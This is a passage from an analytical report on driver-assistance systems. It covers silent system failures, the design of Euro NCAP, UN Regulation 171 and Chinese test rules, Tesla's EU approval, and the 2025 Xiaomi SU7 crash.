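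In about 24 hours of driving they recorded 262 such events, or one every five and a half minutes. Of these, 139 were on rural roads. The two most common kinds, with 24 events each, were drifting towards oncoming traffic and drifting off the edge of the road, both in bends. The drivers rated them 5.4 and 4.7 on average, which the researchers class as moderately critical. The total also includes many harmless events, such as a missed speed-limit sign.

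Some of these failures were silent or nearly silent. Lane centring sometimes shut down in the middle of a bend without telling the driver. In other cases the car failed to recognise the road markings and steered towards the middle of the road. When the cars did announce a shutdown, they did so only as the system switched off, which repeatedly surprised the test drivers. Kühn and colleagues do not report how many shutdowns were silent, so their results show that the problem exists in cars on sale but not how often it occurs.

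The researchers then staged three scenes on a track in Austria, with members of the test group driving. In one, the driver followed another car round a circuit about 15 times at 60 km/h, long enough to get used to the system. The car in front then sped up to 70 km/h before a right-hand bend. The test car followed and drifted partly into the oncoming lane, where a dummy car stood. Sideways acceleration at speed v in a bend of radius r is v²/r, so the increase in speed raises it by 36 per cent. In a bend of 100 metres' radius, it would rise from 2.8 to 3.8 metres per second squared.

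A car could predict this kind of failure. It measures its own speed and can estimate the bend's radius from a map or the lane lines ahead, so it could slow down or alert the driver before the bend. Kühn and colleagues recommend this kind of early warning. Such a warning would be much harder to build for their third scene, in which the car ahead swerves and reveals a cyclist.

Well over half of the participants made mistakes in the staged scenes, such as reacting late or leaving the lane. Yet the cars issued few hands-off warnings, which suggests that most drivers were holding the wheel as instructed. This is a problem for ratings based mainly on driver monitoring, although the researchers did not track gaze. They conclude that none of the three systems is suitable for continuous use on all types of rural road.

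### The Dutch finding of 2020, and what has changed

*How to maximize the road safety benefits of ADAS?* (Tsapi, van der Linde and colleagues, 2020) is a Dutch study for the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs. It examined emergency braking, speed assistance, emergency brake lights, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and driver monitoring. Its summary states that when these functions fail, the car "(almost) never" tells the driver.

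This finding came mainly from a review of documents, not from tests. The researchers found a Volvo source that described notifications for faulty radar and camera sensors in cruise control, but almost nothing about the other five functions. A lack of published information about warnings is weak evidence that cars don't give them. The review includes some road evidence about the failures themselves. In van der Linde's field tests, only one of the cars followed a curve at the maximum permitted speed with lane keeping on.

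Since then, Euro NCAP's blocked-sensor tests have given manufacturers a reason to tell drivers about at least one kind of failure, and UN Regulation 171 has introduced legal requirements for newer systems. The silent shutdowns around Lake Constance show that the Dutch concern still applied to cars approved under the older rules. "Almost never" would be too strong, because those cars did announce some shutdowns, though only as they happened.

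The FIA's next assessment, MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), draws on a survey of almost 13,500 drivers. It shows how drivers respond to assistance they find unreliable, though it did not test whether cars give alerts. About 31 per cent switched lane keeping off, compared with 13 per cent for adaptive cruise control. Drivers were particularly dissatisfied with lane keeping on country roads and in bad weather. Adding warnings might lead more drivers to switch it off. MdynamiX calls for more standards for driver interfaces, and Kühn and colleagues want the same icons in every car.

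### When the manufacturer knows the scenes

Euro NCAP publishes its test speeds, the dimensions of its S-bend and the specification of its dummy car. This is useful because laboratories can repeat the tests, manufacturers can't complain that a rival had an easier scene, and a car that improves in the cut-out test will also be safer behind a van that changes lanes to avoid a queue.

A manufacturer can collect images of the dummy car and tune its software to the published test scenes. Euro NCAP's list of assisted-driving tests contains no trailer across the road, as in the Williston crash, and no crash cushion, as in the Mountain View crash. Euro NCAP could add both, along with a horse or an overturned lorry. Manufacturers would then train their software on these objects, which would be useful, but the test would no longer show how the car responds to something unfamiliar.

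Testers can make a list of tests harder to prepare for by varying the details. In Euro NCAP's tests with stationary and steadily moving vehicles, manufacturers predict their results, and the laboratory checks the highest speed at which they expect full avoidance, the highest at which they expect a partial result, and one speed picked at random. The laboratory also chooses at random between two positions for a parked car beside or in front of a stationary motorcycle. UDV's researchers used a more general method, starting with a type of road event, such as drifting out of a bend, then setting ranges for speed and radius and choosing exact values for the track. A rating body could publish the ranges and draw the values on the day of the test. This would catch software tuned to a single bend, but would miss failures on objects nobody has thought to include.

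An unannounced scene would test for this problem more directly. Neither Euro NCAP protocol contains one, and all the random choices described above come from published lists. For systems that work only on mapped motorways, Euro NCAP even recommends that the manufacturer enter the test track in the car's map as a motorway before the unresponsive-driver test, because otherwise the system might not switch on. A laboratory could still keep one obstacle secret each year, use it on every car and publish it afterwards, although a single obstacle might favour one manufacturer by chance.

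Simulation can cover far more scenes than a track. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used it to search for situations that their monitor got wrong, but they had access to the driving software, which a rating body normally doesn't. Euro NCAP accepts manufacturers' data from hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which engineers feed simulated signals to real car electronics, but only as supporting evidence that a car displays certain kinds of speed limit correctly. To extend this approach to alerts, the laboratory would need a way to choose the scenes and check that the simulated camera images resemble real ones.

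Public roads produce surprises without anyone having to invent them, but slowly. Euro NCAP's laboratories already drive at least 2,000 kilometres through three to five countries, partly at night, to check the speed-limit display. At an average of 80 km/h, that takes 25 hours, about as long as the UDV drives. Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar scene and fails silently once in 1,000 hours (an invented rate). The chance of seeing at least one such failure in h hours is

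P = 1 − e^(−h/1000)

In 25 hours of testing, the chance is about 2.5 per cent. A laboratory would need about 3,000 hours to raise it to 95 per cent, and would have to repeat the tests for each model and perhaps after each major software update.

Insurance and crash records cover many more hours of driving, and IIHS has used them to study whether partial automation prevents crashes. They include any unusual scenes the drivers met, but a crash record rarely shows whether the car gave an alert. Yang and colleagues' method would allow researchers to record status messages from ordinary cars in daily use. This could provide both the hours and the alerts, but someone would also have to establish what was on the road.

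## UN Regulation 171 and its use in Europe

UN Regulation 171 requires a car with a Level 2 system to tell its driver about limits that the system detects. It does not require an alert for limits the system cannot detect, but the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that the car is safe without one. The regulation entered into force on 22 September 2024 and sets much shorter deadlines for attention alerts than Regulation 79. Amendments have since allowed hands-free driving and manoeuvres that the car starts itself. For its supervised Full Self-Driving, Tesla instead relied on an exemption for new technology, which EU countries may vote on on 15 December 2026.

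Under type approval, a national authority uses documents and tests to check whether a vehicle model meets the rules before the manufacturer may sell it. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept that approval.

### What the car must tell its driver

The original version, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, uses different wording for three kinds of requirement. A system must always do what the regulation says it "shall" do. It may not always be able to do what it "shall aim to" do. If the system "shall be designed to" do something, the authority mainly examines the design. When a system does not meet a requirement of either of the two weaker kinds, "shall aim to" and "shall be designed to", the manufacturer must show why this happened and how the system still avoids unreasonable risk (Annex 3, paragraph 1).

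A "system boundary" is a limit set by the manufacturer, or a condition that affects how well the system works (2.5). The term means much the same as "operational design domain".

| Situation | What the car must do | Deadline | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system identifies that it has passed a boundary | Go into standby and notify the driver | Immediately | 5.3.5.1 |
| The system identifies that it is approaching a boundary | Inform the driver | "Appropriate lead time" | 5.3.5.5 |
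| The system detects a failure, such as a blocked sensor | End the affected assistance safely and show at least a visual signal | No figure | 5.4.1 to 5.4.2.2 |
| The driver needs to do something, such as take control | Inform or warn the driver | "Timely" | 5.5.4.1.1, 5.5.4.1.2 |

None of these deadlines is given in seconds, so the authority has to decide what counts as appropriate. If it accepted three seconds' notice of a stationary object at motorway speed, almost no driver could stop in time.

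### Hands, eyes and the unresponsive driver

The regulation sets deadlines in seconds for attention alerts. The system must monitor the driver's hands and gaze (5.5.4.2.1.1), and looking at the dashboard doesn't count as watching the road (5.5.4.2.5.2). The times below are the latest permitted at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel (5.5.4.2.6).

| | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, eyes confirmed on the road |
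|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| Alert to take control at once | 13 s | None required | None required |
| Car starts its response to an unavailable driver | 18 s | 25 s | 30 s |

Regulation 79 allows 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before the first visual warning, and that rule does not cover where the driver is looking. The new limits are a clear improvement, though a car at 120 km/h still travels 167 metres in five seconds. If a driver had looked away at the moment the Tesla at Mountain View steered out of its lane, a system that waited the full five seconds would have prompted the driver to pay attention only 0.9 seconds before impact.

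The alert at 13 seconds, the last stage of the attention alert, tells the driver to take control because of inattention, not because of a problem on the road. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop (5.3.7.3.1). Cars that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to change lanes during such a stop on a motorway (5.3.7.3.2). If the car has to respond this way more than once in a trip, the manufacturer must have a way to keep the driver from switching the system back on until the next start (5.5.4.2.8.1).

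The regulation's introduction states that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver looking at a stopped lorry and waiting for the car to brake would pass all of these checks.

### A limit that the system cannot detect

The system has to tell the driver about a limit or failure only if it has detected it. Paragraph 5.5.4.1.1 lists a boundary that the system has detected, a "detected upcoming system boundary" and "detected failures". A system is in active mode when it "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and is assisting the driver (2.18.1). If a car enters fog that the system does not detect, the system therefore stays active and the duty to alert the driver does not arise. The manufacturer may still have to answer for the missed detection, since the system "shall aim to" detect its boundaries (5.3.5.1).

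Paragraph 5.3.5.4 requires the manufacturer to document each declared boundary that the system cannot detect and to justify, to the authority's satisfaction, how the inability to detect it "does not affect the safe operation" of the system. The manufacturer must also describe what happens if the system stays active beyond a boundary (5.3.5.2.2) and design the system so that the driver has time to intervene (5.3.6.1).

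The obvious justification for not warning the driver is that the driver is already watching the road. The introduction to UN Regulation 171 states that a system may not recognise some conditions and that the driver is expected to be in control at all times. This justification is stronger for thick fog than for fading lane paint, which Koopman gives as an example of a limit that drivers can't judge.

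In the Mountain View crash, Regulation 171 would have required an immediate alert if Autosteer had detected that it had lost the lane and Tesla had declared lane loss as a system boundary. It would not have required an alert if Autosteer had followed the wrong line without detecting a problem.

A missed object, like the trailer at Williston, may not involve a system boundary. It isn't necessarily a "failure" either, because Annex 3 uses that word for the effects of a fault (2.13), and a detector that overlooks something may be working as built. Such a miss could still breach the separate requirement that the system assess and respond to its surroundings (5.3.2). The manufacturer's safety analysis must also consider how a fault-free system can create danger through "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment" (Annex 3, 3.4.4). The regulation is therefore meant to reduce such misses during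 design and approval, but it doesn't entitle the driver to a warning when one happens on the road.

That is probably as much as a regulator can demand, since no software can report everything it misses. But unless the authority is strict, the rule is easier on manufacturers whose systems detect less. If a system detects haze as a boundary, it must go into standby and notify the driver every time, which will irritate some customers. If it cannot detect haze, the manufacturer has to write a justification instead.

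### Documents, audit and tests

The manufacturer must explain what each feature can detect, using a checklist that includes fog, light, road surface, lane markings and roadworks (Annex 3, Appendix 3). It also completes a form about road events such as toll stations, lane closures, junctions and traffic lights (Appendix 4). For each event, the manufacturer states whether it is a system boundary and whether the system can't respond, responds when it detects the event, or can give an early warning. If this form had applied to Autopilot in 2019, Tesla would have had to tell an authority what the car would do at a junction like the one near Key Largo.

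The documents must specify the warning signal for each failure condition (Annex 3, 3.4.4.1). The authority simulates faults in one or more components, one at a time (4.1.2). It must also check some situations in which drivers may struggle to keep control at the system's limits; the regulation's example is an "object difficult to detect" (4.4). The manufacturer keeps the detailed safety analysis, which is confidential but open to inspection by the authority (3.1.1).

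The track tests in Annex 4 resemble Euro NCAP's, with stationary cars, a cut-out and, for systems that work off the motorway, pedestrians and cyclists. The manufacturer declares the highest speed at which the car can avoid a collision. The authority tests that claim and then varies details such as the target's type, position and speed. It chooses the combinations (3.1.6.1), which makes them harder to prepare for than a published list. Paragraph 3.1.3 also allows it to stage difficult conditions but doesn't require it to.

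To claim a capability, the manufacturer must provide evidence that the car succeeds in at least 90 per cent of the corresponding tests (Appendix 4). The authority runs each basic test twice and repeats it once if one of the runs fails. Two successes are enough (3.1.6.2). If the car succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing is

P = p² + 2p²(1 − p)

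A car that succeeds nine times in ten would pass 97 per cent of the time, but one that succeeds only seven times in ten would still pass 78 per cent of the time. The authority can order more runs, but unless it does, the 90 per cent claim depends mostly on the manufacturer's own evidence.

In one test, the authority picks a bend and a speed that require sideways acceleration that exceeds the manufacturer's declared maximum by more than 0.3 metres per second squared (4.2.5.1.1.1.2). For a car with a declared maximum of 3, in a bend of 100 metres' radius, that means a little over 65 km/h. If a front tyre begins to cross the lane marking, steering support must not stop suddenly, and the car must give a visual warning together with a sound or vibration (5.3.7.1.4). This addresses the silent shutdowns that the German insurers' test drivers experienced in bends around Lake Constance. But the warning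 comes when the car is already leaving its lane, so the separate requirement that the system be able to slow down for bends (5.3.7.1.1.1) will probably prevent more accidents.

### Reporting after sale

Manufacturers must notify the authority "as soon as practical" when they learn of a collision in which someone needed medical help or an airbag or similar device went off (2.27, 7.2.1.1). The rule applies if the system was on at the time or had been in the previous five seconds. NHTSA's visibility investigation uses a 15-second window, so it would include some crashes that the UN rule leaves out.

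Each year, the manufacturer must also report the distance driven with the system, the number of times it responded to an unavailable driver, and how often it switched itself off because it had detected a failure or passed a boundary (7.2.3.1). As with a search of Tesla's logs for detected fog, these figures can make a system that misses most of its boundaries look better than one that detects them all, because missed boundaries aren't counted. The regulation's list doesn't include how often drivers braked or steered suddenly against the system, which would help to show the difference.

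Software records should be better in Europe than in the US, where NHTSA had to ask which Teslas had the improved fog detection. Regulation 171 requires an identification number for the approved software or a declaration of the versions involved (10.1). It also requires manufacturers to notify the authority of every modification to the approved type (11.1).

### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres that the car starts

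The original version had only the word "Reserved" in place of its paragraphs on hands-free driving and most of those on system-initiated manoeuvres. The first major amendment, the 01 series, filled them in. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes provisions for systems that start manoeuvres themselves, omit requests to hold the steering wheel, or do both. The amendment became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

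A second major amendment, the 02 series, would allow more. In January 2026 GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, adopted a draft and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. In April, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) listed the amendment as still under review. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), the road-safety group for which Mütze works, describes the draft in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026). Under the draft, a car could start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere, including in towns. Further proposals, submitted for a meeting in May 2026, would amend the original paragraphs on system boundaries, among others.

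With these changes, a silent failure can cause harm in more ways. A car that holds its lane can hit something it has failed to detect ahead, and one that pulls out by itself can also hit something undetected alongside or behind it. The original text already prohibited a system from starting a manoeuvre if it detected a risk of collision (5.3.7.2.1.4), and called for it to inform the driver at least three seconds beforehand "where possible" (5.5.4.1.9.1). In those three seconds, the driver has to notice the message, check the mirrors and decide whether the car has missed anything.

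For lane changes, the regulation also has a safeguard that does not depend on detecting the other vehicle. If the sensors find nothing approaching in the target lane, the system must assume that a car is coming up at the edge of their rearward range, at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower (6.2.4.2). That imagined car must not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, or come closer than the distance the Level 2 car travels in one second. If v is the Level 2 car's speed and Δv is how much faster the other car is going, the sensors need a clear view back of at least

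d = 0.4Δv + Δv²/(2 × 3) + v × 1

For a car pulling out at 60 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit, this gives about 87 metres. A car whose sensors reach only 60 metres would have to stay in its lane or speed up first. The rule covers vehicles beyond the sensors' range but not a motorcycle 20 metres back that the system has failed to detect. It still limits what the car may do when information is missing, even if the driver never receives an alert.

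### Objections and the case for the rules

ETSC's main worry is that better assistance makes drivers less attentive. Its paper *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, written while the regulation was still in draft, cites research by Dunn and colleagues, who found that drivers experienced with such systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues found that the longer drivers had used assistance, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. Mütze's objection to relying on the driver to make up for weaker systems is also stronger when the car starts manoeuvres by itself.

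Norway and China also raised doubts at the January 2026 meeting. Norway welcomed the draft's stronger driver monitoring but warned that hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. China, which was preparing its own standard, asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. That explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it doesn't answer China's question. GRVA's chair said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations, which suggests that the working party had little data of its own.

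Regulators argue that these systems were coming onto the market anyway. Regulation 79 has separate requirements for each kind of steering function, and Regulation 171, according to its introduction, fills a gap for systems that go further. The introduction also argues that audits, tests and monitoring after sale together compensate for situations that nobody has tested directly. It says that Level 2 systems make driving more comfortable and reduce the driver's workload, although the Department for Transport's review gives the workload claim little support. CLEPA, the association of European automotive suppliers, helped to develop the regulation and says that it improves vehicle safety.

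On warnings, the regulators' case for the original text is stronger than their critics' case against it, because the older rule did not require gaze monitoring or make manufacturers account for limits that their systems can't detect. The amendments are harder to justify, because taking hands off the wheel removes a source of information that helped drivers in the Delft experiment react faster, and regulators extended the permission for hands-off driving before they had much evidence from the road.

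### Tesla's application in the Netherlands

Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving reached Europe through Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) describes this as an exemption for new technologies that do not comply with existing rules. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing. RDW stressed that the system is driver assistance and that the driver remains responsible. Other EU countries could then recognise the approval individually, and 11 had done so by 19 November, when Italy joined.

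The approval file is not public, so outsiders cannot see which limits Tesla said the system could not detect, how the company justified them, or what RDW's tests showed about alerts. They also cannot check how RDW assessed the visibility warnings that NHTSA is still investigating in the US.

In June the Dutch authority RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the software "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. That is about 600 kilometres per car. Even if "relevant" covered every serious crash, zero in 24 million kilometres would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to one serious crash per eight million kilometres. The count may also leave out cases where a car failed without warning but its driver corrected it in time.

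The objections from other countries have mostly concerned speed and attention. Tesla's software let drivers set a "speed offset", a percentage by which the car would exceed the posted limit. Sweden's Transport Administration wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. Bhattacharjee reports in *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech* that ETSC urged regulators in September to reject the system for the same reason. Regulation 171 allows a driver to choose a higher speed but forbids a default offset above the limit (5.3.7.4.9), which sounds very much like Tesla's speed offset.

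Germany negotiated a compromise that cut the maximum offset from 50 to 10 per cent. The lower offset gives drivers more time to respond to a warning, although the dispute was not about warnings. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, a driver alerted 100 metres before a stopped car would have 2.4 seconds until impact at 150 km/h and 3.3 seconds at 110 km/h. After pressure from the German transport ministry, Tesla also changed the product's name in Europe to Tesla Assisted Driving. Regulation 171 bars manufacturers from misleading customers about a system's capabilities or level of automation (5.6).

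France's position is less clear. TechCentral.ie reports that France has raised concerns about speeding and driver attention and will not authorise the system as it stands. *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), on the French Tesla enthusiast site Tesla Mag, says the government has not made its position public.

France's vote matters because EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. By Tesla Mag's count, the 12 countries that already allow the system have 28.6 per cent. Adding Germany, which supports EU approval, would bring the total to 47.1 per cent. Adding France as well would bring it to 62.4 per cent, but supporters would still need at least one more country. Without France, they would need enough of the other 13 countries to cover nearly half of those countries' combined population. The 12 may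 not all vote in favour, since a country that recognised the Dutch approval at home may still vote against EU-wide approval.

The committee of national experts that will decide on the request discussed it in June and October 2026 without voting. The European Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December and set aside half an hour for the item, "with possible vote". Grassi described the postponement on 2 December in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre encore*. At that time the outcome was still open, and the Commission could postpone the vote again. If the committee rejects the request, the Danish road authority expects the Dutch approval to lapse after six months, and every country that relied on it would have to withdraw its own approval.

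## The 2025 Xiaomi crash and China's Level 2 rules

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 using its Level 2 system hit a concrete barrier at motorway roadworks in Anhui province, eastern China, killing all three people on board. The car warned its driver about an obstacle, so the system did not fail silently, but by Xiaomi's account the warning came only two to four seconds before impact. China's mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems takes effect on 1 January 2027. The published draft includes tests of whether a car can avoid roadworks and stationary obstacles by itself, but sets no minimum time for warning the driver about them.

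### Two to four seconds

The SU7 is the first electric car from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company. Its Navigate on Autopilot (NOA) function manages speed, lane changes and ramps on motorways, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) cites Xiaomi's statement that, on the night of the crash, barriers closed the car's lane and traffic had to cross to the opposite side of the road. SHINE's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reproduces Xiaomi's summary of the car's log.

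| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA on, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Attention alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Attention alert asking the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Alert: "Obstacle ahead"; the car begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, steers 22 degrees left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Steering 1 degree right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the concrete barrier |

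Xiaomi estimated the impact speed at 97 km/h. If the car slowed steadily from 116 km/h, it travelled between 59 and 118 metres after the alert. The table compares two ways of using that distance, both assuming braking at 6 metres per second squared. In the last column, the car holds its speed until the driver brakes.

| Time from alert to impact | Distance left at the alert | Car brakes hard at once | Driver brakes hard after 1 second |
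|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 59 m | Hits at 65 km/h | Hits at 96 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 89 m | Just stops | Hits at 68 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 118 m | Stops 32 m short | Hits at 8 km/h |

The driver took control within about a second, faster than the average attentive driver in the Leeds experiment. That was enough time to take in the alert and start steering and braking. In the remaining one to three seconds, the driver had to find a way through the barriers in the dark, choose between steering and braking, and complete the manoeuvre. The driver may have turned left to follow the diversion, but nobody has established this.

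The car didn't brake hard by itself either. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) reports that, according to Xiaomi, automatic emergency braking did not activate because it did not support water barriers (plastic roadworks barriers weighted with water). NOA had therefore detected an obstacle that the emergency brakes were not designed to stop for. Xiaomi's summary doesn't show when the cameras could first have detected the barriers, or whether the car had recognised any roadworks signs before them. An alert at such a sign could have given the driver much more time.

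### What rests on Xiaomi's account

The times, speeds and pedal positions all come from Xiaomi, which gave the data to the police on 31 March and said it had not yet had access to the wreck. News reports differ on the handover. Daily Sabah reports that the car handed control to the driver, while CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi discloses logs after SU7’s fatal crash that killed 3 students* (2025) reports that the warnings prompted the driver to take control. The driver would have had to steer at once if the system switched itself off at the alert, but would have had a little more time to look if it kept steering.

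Tongling city authorities set up a special investigation team, according to Jiemian's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. No official finding on the cause appears to have followed. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s over a safety risk in their driver assistance. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the deaths directly to the system's failure to detect hazards and alert the driver adequately. The database's classification is based on news reports, not a crash investigation.

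### From restrictions to a mandatory standard

China had begun to tighten its rules before the crash. A February 2025 notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the market regulator covered product approval, recalls and remote software updates. In April the ministry told carmakers to test their systems thoroughly and not to exaggerate the systems' abilities in advertising.

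Work on the mandatory standard had started in January 2024, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's drafting notes, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025). The drafters put together the first complete version between 21 and 29 April 2025, a few weeks after the crash. The crash may have influenced the text, but it can't have prompted the project.

The standard, GB 47955—2026, is now final. The ministry announced it on 2 July 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard covers basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, and Xiaomi's NOA belongs to the last group. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China have Level 2 functions.

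The drafting notes propose that new models comply from January 2027 and already approved models from January 2028. Each group would get another year to meet the data-recording rules. The ministry reasoned that software changes take three months to a year, whereas adding hardware such as a recorder takes about two years.

### Alerts about the system's limits

The clauses and figures below come from the September 2025 consultation draft of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), and the final text may differ. The manufacturer of a navigation-assisted system must list the limits of the system's operational design domain that the car can detect, explain how the car detects them, and list the limits it cannot detect (4.3.2). When the car is about to cross a limit it has detected, it must alert the driver. Once it has crossed the limit, it must signal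 the driver to take control at once, using light, sound, and vibration or another signal the driver can feel, and end its assistance in a controllable way (4.3.4).

Like UN Regulation 171, the draft allows for limits the system can't detect, but calls for the manufacturer to explain why the system is still safe (4.3.6). In an example from the drafting notes, a manufacturer declares heavy dust to be a limit, but the car can't measure visibility. The system could instead be designed not to activate when its sensors are too obstructed or when it can recognise only a short stretch of lane line. This is better than relying on the driver to notice the dust, because the car can measure both conditions. A manufacturer may offer a different justification.

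The draft also requires designers to allow for the driver's reaction time when the car reaches a limit (4.4.1), but it doesn't specify how many seconds. A testing body would have to decide whether an alert like the one in Anhui came early enough.

Two track tests check these alerts directly. The car drives into at least 200 metres of artificial rain or fog that is worse than the manufacturer says the system can handle, and the testers record whether the system tells the driver to take control before the car comes out. If the manufacturer claims the system works in fog with visibility between 200 and 500 metres, the testers set visibility to about 150 metres. These tests are closer to the failures in NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving than any of Euro NCAP's tests are.

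The manufacturer recommends the test speed, however, and a slower car has more time to detect the fog. A car takes 7.2 seconds to cover 200 metres at 100 km/h, and 12 seconds at 60 km/h. The test also doesn't apply to a system that its manufacturer declares fit for the thickest fog. According to the drafting notes, a system that supports driving in fog is instead tested with a stationary car at an angle in the lane.

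Most of these requirements don't apply to basic systems. The draft requires basic systems to detect faults and monitor the driver, but exempts them from the clauses on limits and the staged scenes with obstacles. They must instead meet parts of two older standards, and they may operate only on motorways and urban expressways. According to Gasgoo, just over 30 per cent of models have navigation assistance, so more than half of new Level 2 cars may be exempt from the clauses on limits.

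### Watching the driver

The draft sets the same deadlines for the first attention alerts as UN Regulation 171. If the driver keeps looking away, however, the car may wait up to 23 seconds before it begins to stop, five seconds longer than under the UN rules.

Other parts of the draft are stricter. It does not allow hands-free driving, which the UN rules now permit on motorways. A driver who triggers three escalated attention alerts in 30 minutes cannot use the system for at least 30 minutes. The car must also check, through a login or biometric identification, that the driver has completed training on the system. At least every 30 days, the driver must confirm that they have read and understood the instructions.

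These rules address distraction and misunderstanding, and they might have made the Anhui driver more cautious near roadworks. But Xiaomi's summary lists only two attention alerts in 17 minutes, too few to lock the driver out of the system. The second came more than seven and a half minutes before the obstacle alert. Even a trained driver with both hands on the wheel would have had only two to four seconds to react after the obstacle alert.

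### The staged scenes and how to pass them

The draft contains 46 track tests, and testers repeat 16 of them in the dark if the system works at night. In most of the obstacle tests, the car approaches at the highest speed the driver can set. The table lists the tests most like the failures in this and earlier crashes.

| Scene | What is in the lane | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned car | A car on its side across the lane, roof towards the test car | No collision |
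| Cut-out | The vehicle ahead changes lanes 3 seconds before hitting a stationary car | No collision |
| Roadworks | A row of traffic cones closes the road ahead | No collision |
| Obstacle | A brown cardboard box, 50 cm on each side | No collision, or an impact at a "safe" speed |

The system must also remain active (4.1.9). The clause gives no figure for a safe speed. It exempts cars that lack certain lane-change, roundabout or turning functions from the corresponding tests, but it does not exempt cars whose manufacturer declares roadworks outside the system's limits.

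The roadworks test has two parts. The car first passes signs announcing the roadworks and the loss of a lane, and the testers record its speed 150 metres beyond the last sign. It then approaches the cones at that speed, so the second part is easier for a car that recognised the signs and slowed down. Slowing early in this way could have helped in Anhui.

Under clause 4.1.9, the system should alert the driver to a risk of collision, but the pass criteria set no deadline for the alert. According to the drafting notes, a car passes if its automatic emergency braking or steering prevents the crash. A car could therefore pass with an alert that comes too late for any driver to act on, as long as the car itself prevents the crash.

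This is a reasonable choice for obstacles the car detects late, because automatic braking doesn't have to wait for a person. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 93 metres to stop from 120 km/h, or 143 metres if a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond first. It also gives Xiaomi and other manufacturers a reason to make emergency braking work for roadworks equipment. A manufacturer whose car can't stop in time could lower the maximum speed, since stopping from 100 km/h takes only 64 metres. None of this helps if the car doesn't detect the obstacle at all.

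### Beyond the listed scenes

The draft also has an annex on dangers that arise when the system works as designed. According to the drafting notes, its scenes include a night-time diversion around roadworks, an angled car in a tunnel where the light changes suddenly, and a child stepping out from behind a vehicle. The diversion closely resembles the Anhui crash. In trials of this annex, testers also checked whether the car alerted the driver and allowed a reasonable reaction time, so alerts may count for more here than in the main track tests.

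The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says these scenes are only representative and are meant to confirm the measures a manufacturer has taken for similar scenes. Passing them is fairly good evidence that a car can handle the same scene at a different speed or bend radius, but weaker evidence that it can handle a different object. A car may avoid every cone and still have no emergency braking for water barriers, as was the case with the SU7 by Xiaomi's account. The draft cites the national standards for plastic barriers and crash barrels, so some of the scenes probably include them, but no list can cover every object.

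Each track test also consists of a single run, so a car that avoids a crash seven times in ten has a 70 per cent chance of passing that scene. The whole set is more demanding than any one test, though only for the scenes it contains. A car that succeeds 95 per cent of the time in each of 20 independent scenes has only a 36 per cent chance of passing all 20, unless the rules allow repeats.

Road tests expose a system to some scenes the testers did not plan. The system must complete 72 hours on motorways and expressways, and another 72 on other roads if it works there. If a car met an unfamiliar scene and failed without warning the driver once in 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 7 per cent in 72 hours and about 13 per cent in 144. That rate is the invented one used earlier for Euro NCAP's laboratories. The testing body also examines the manufacturer's safety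 analysis, which may matter more than the road tests for objects outside the list.

### Recording the last seconds

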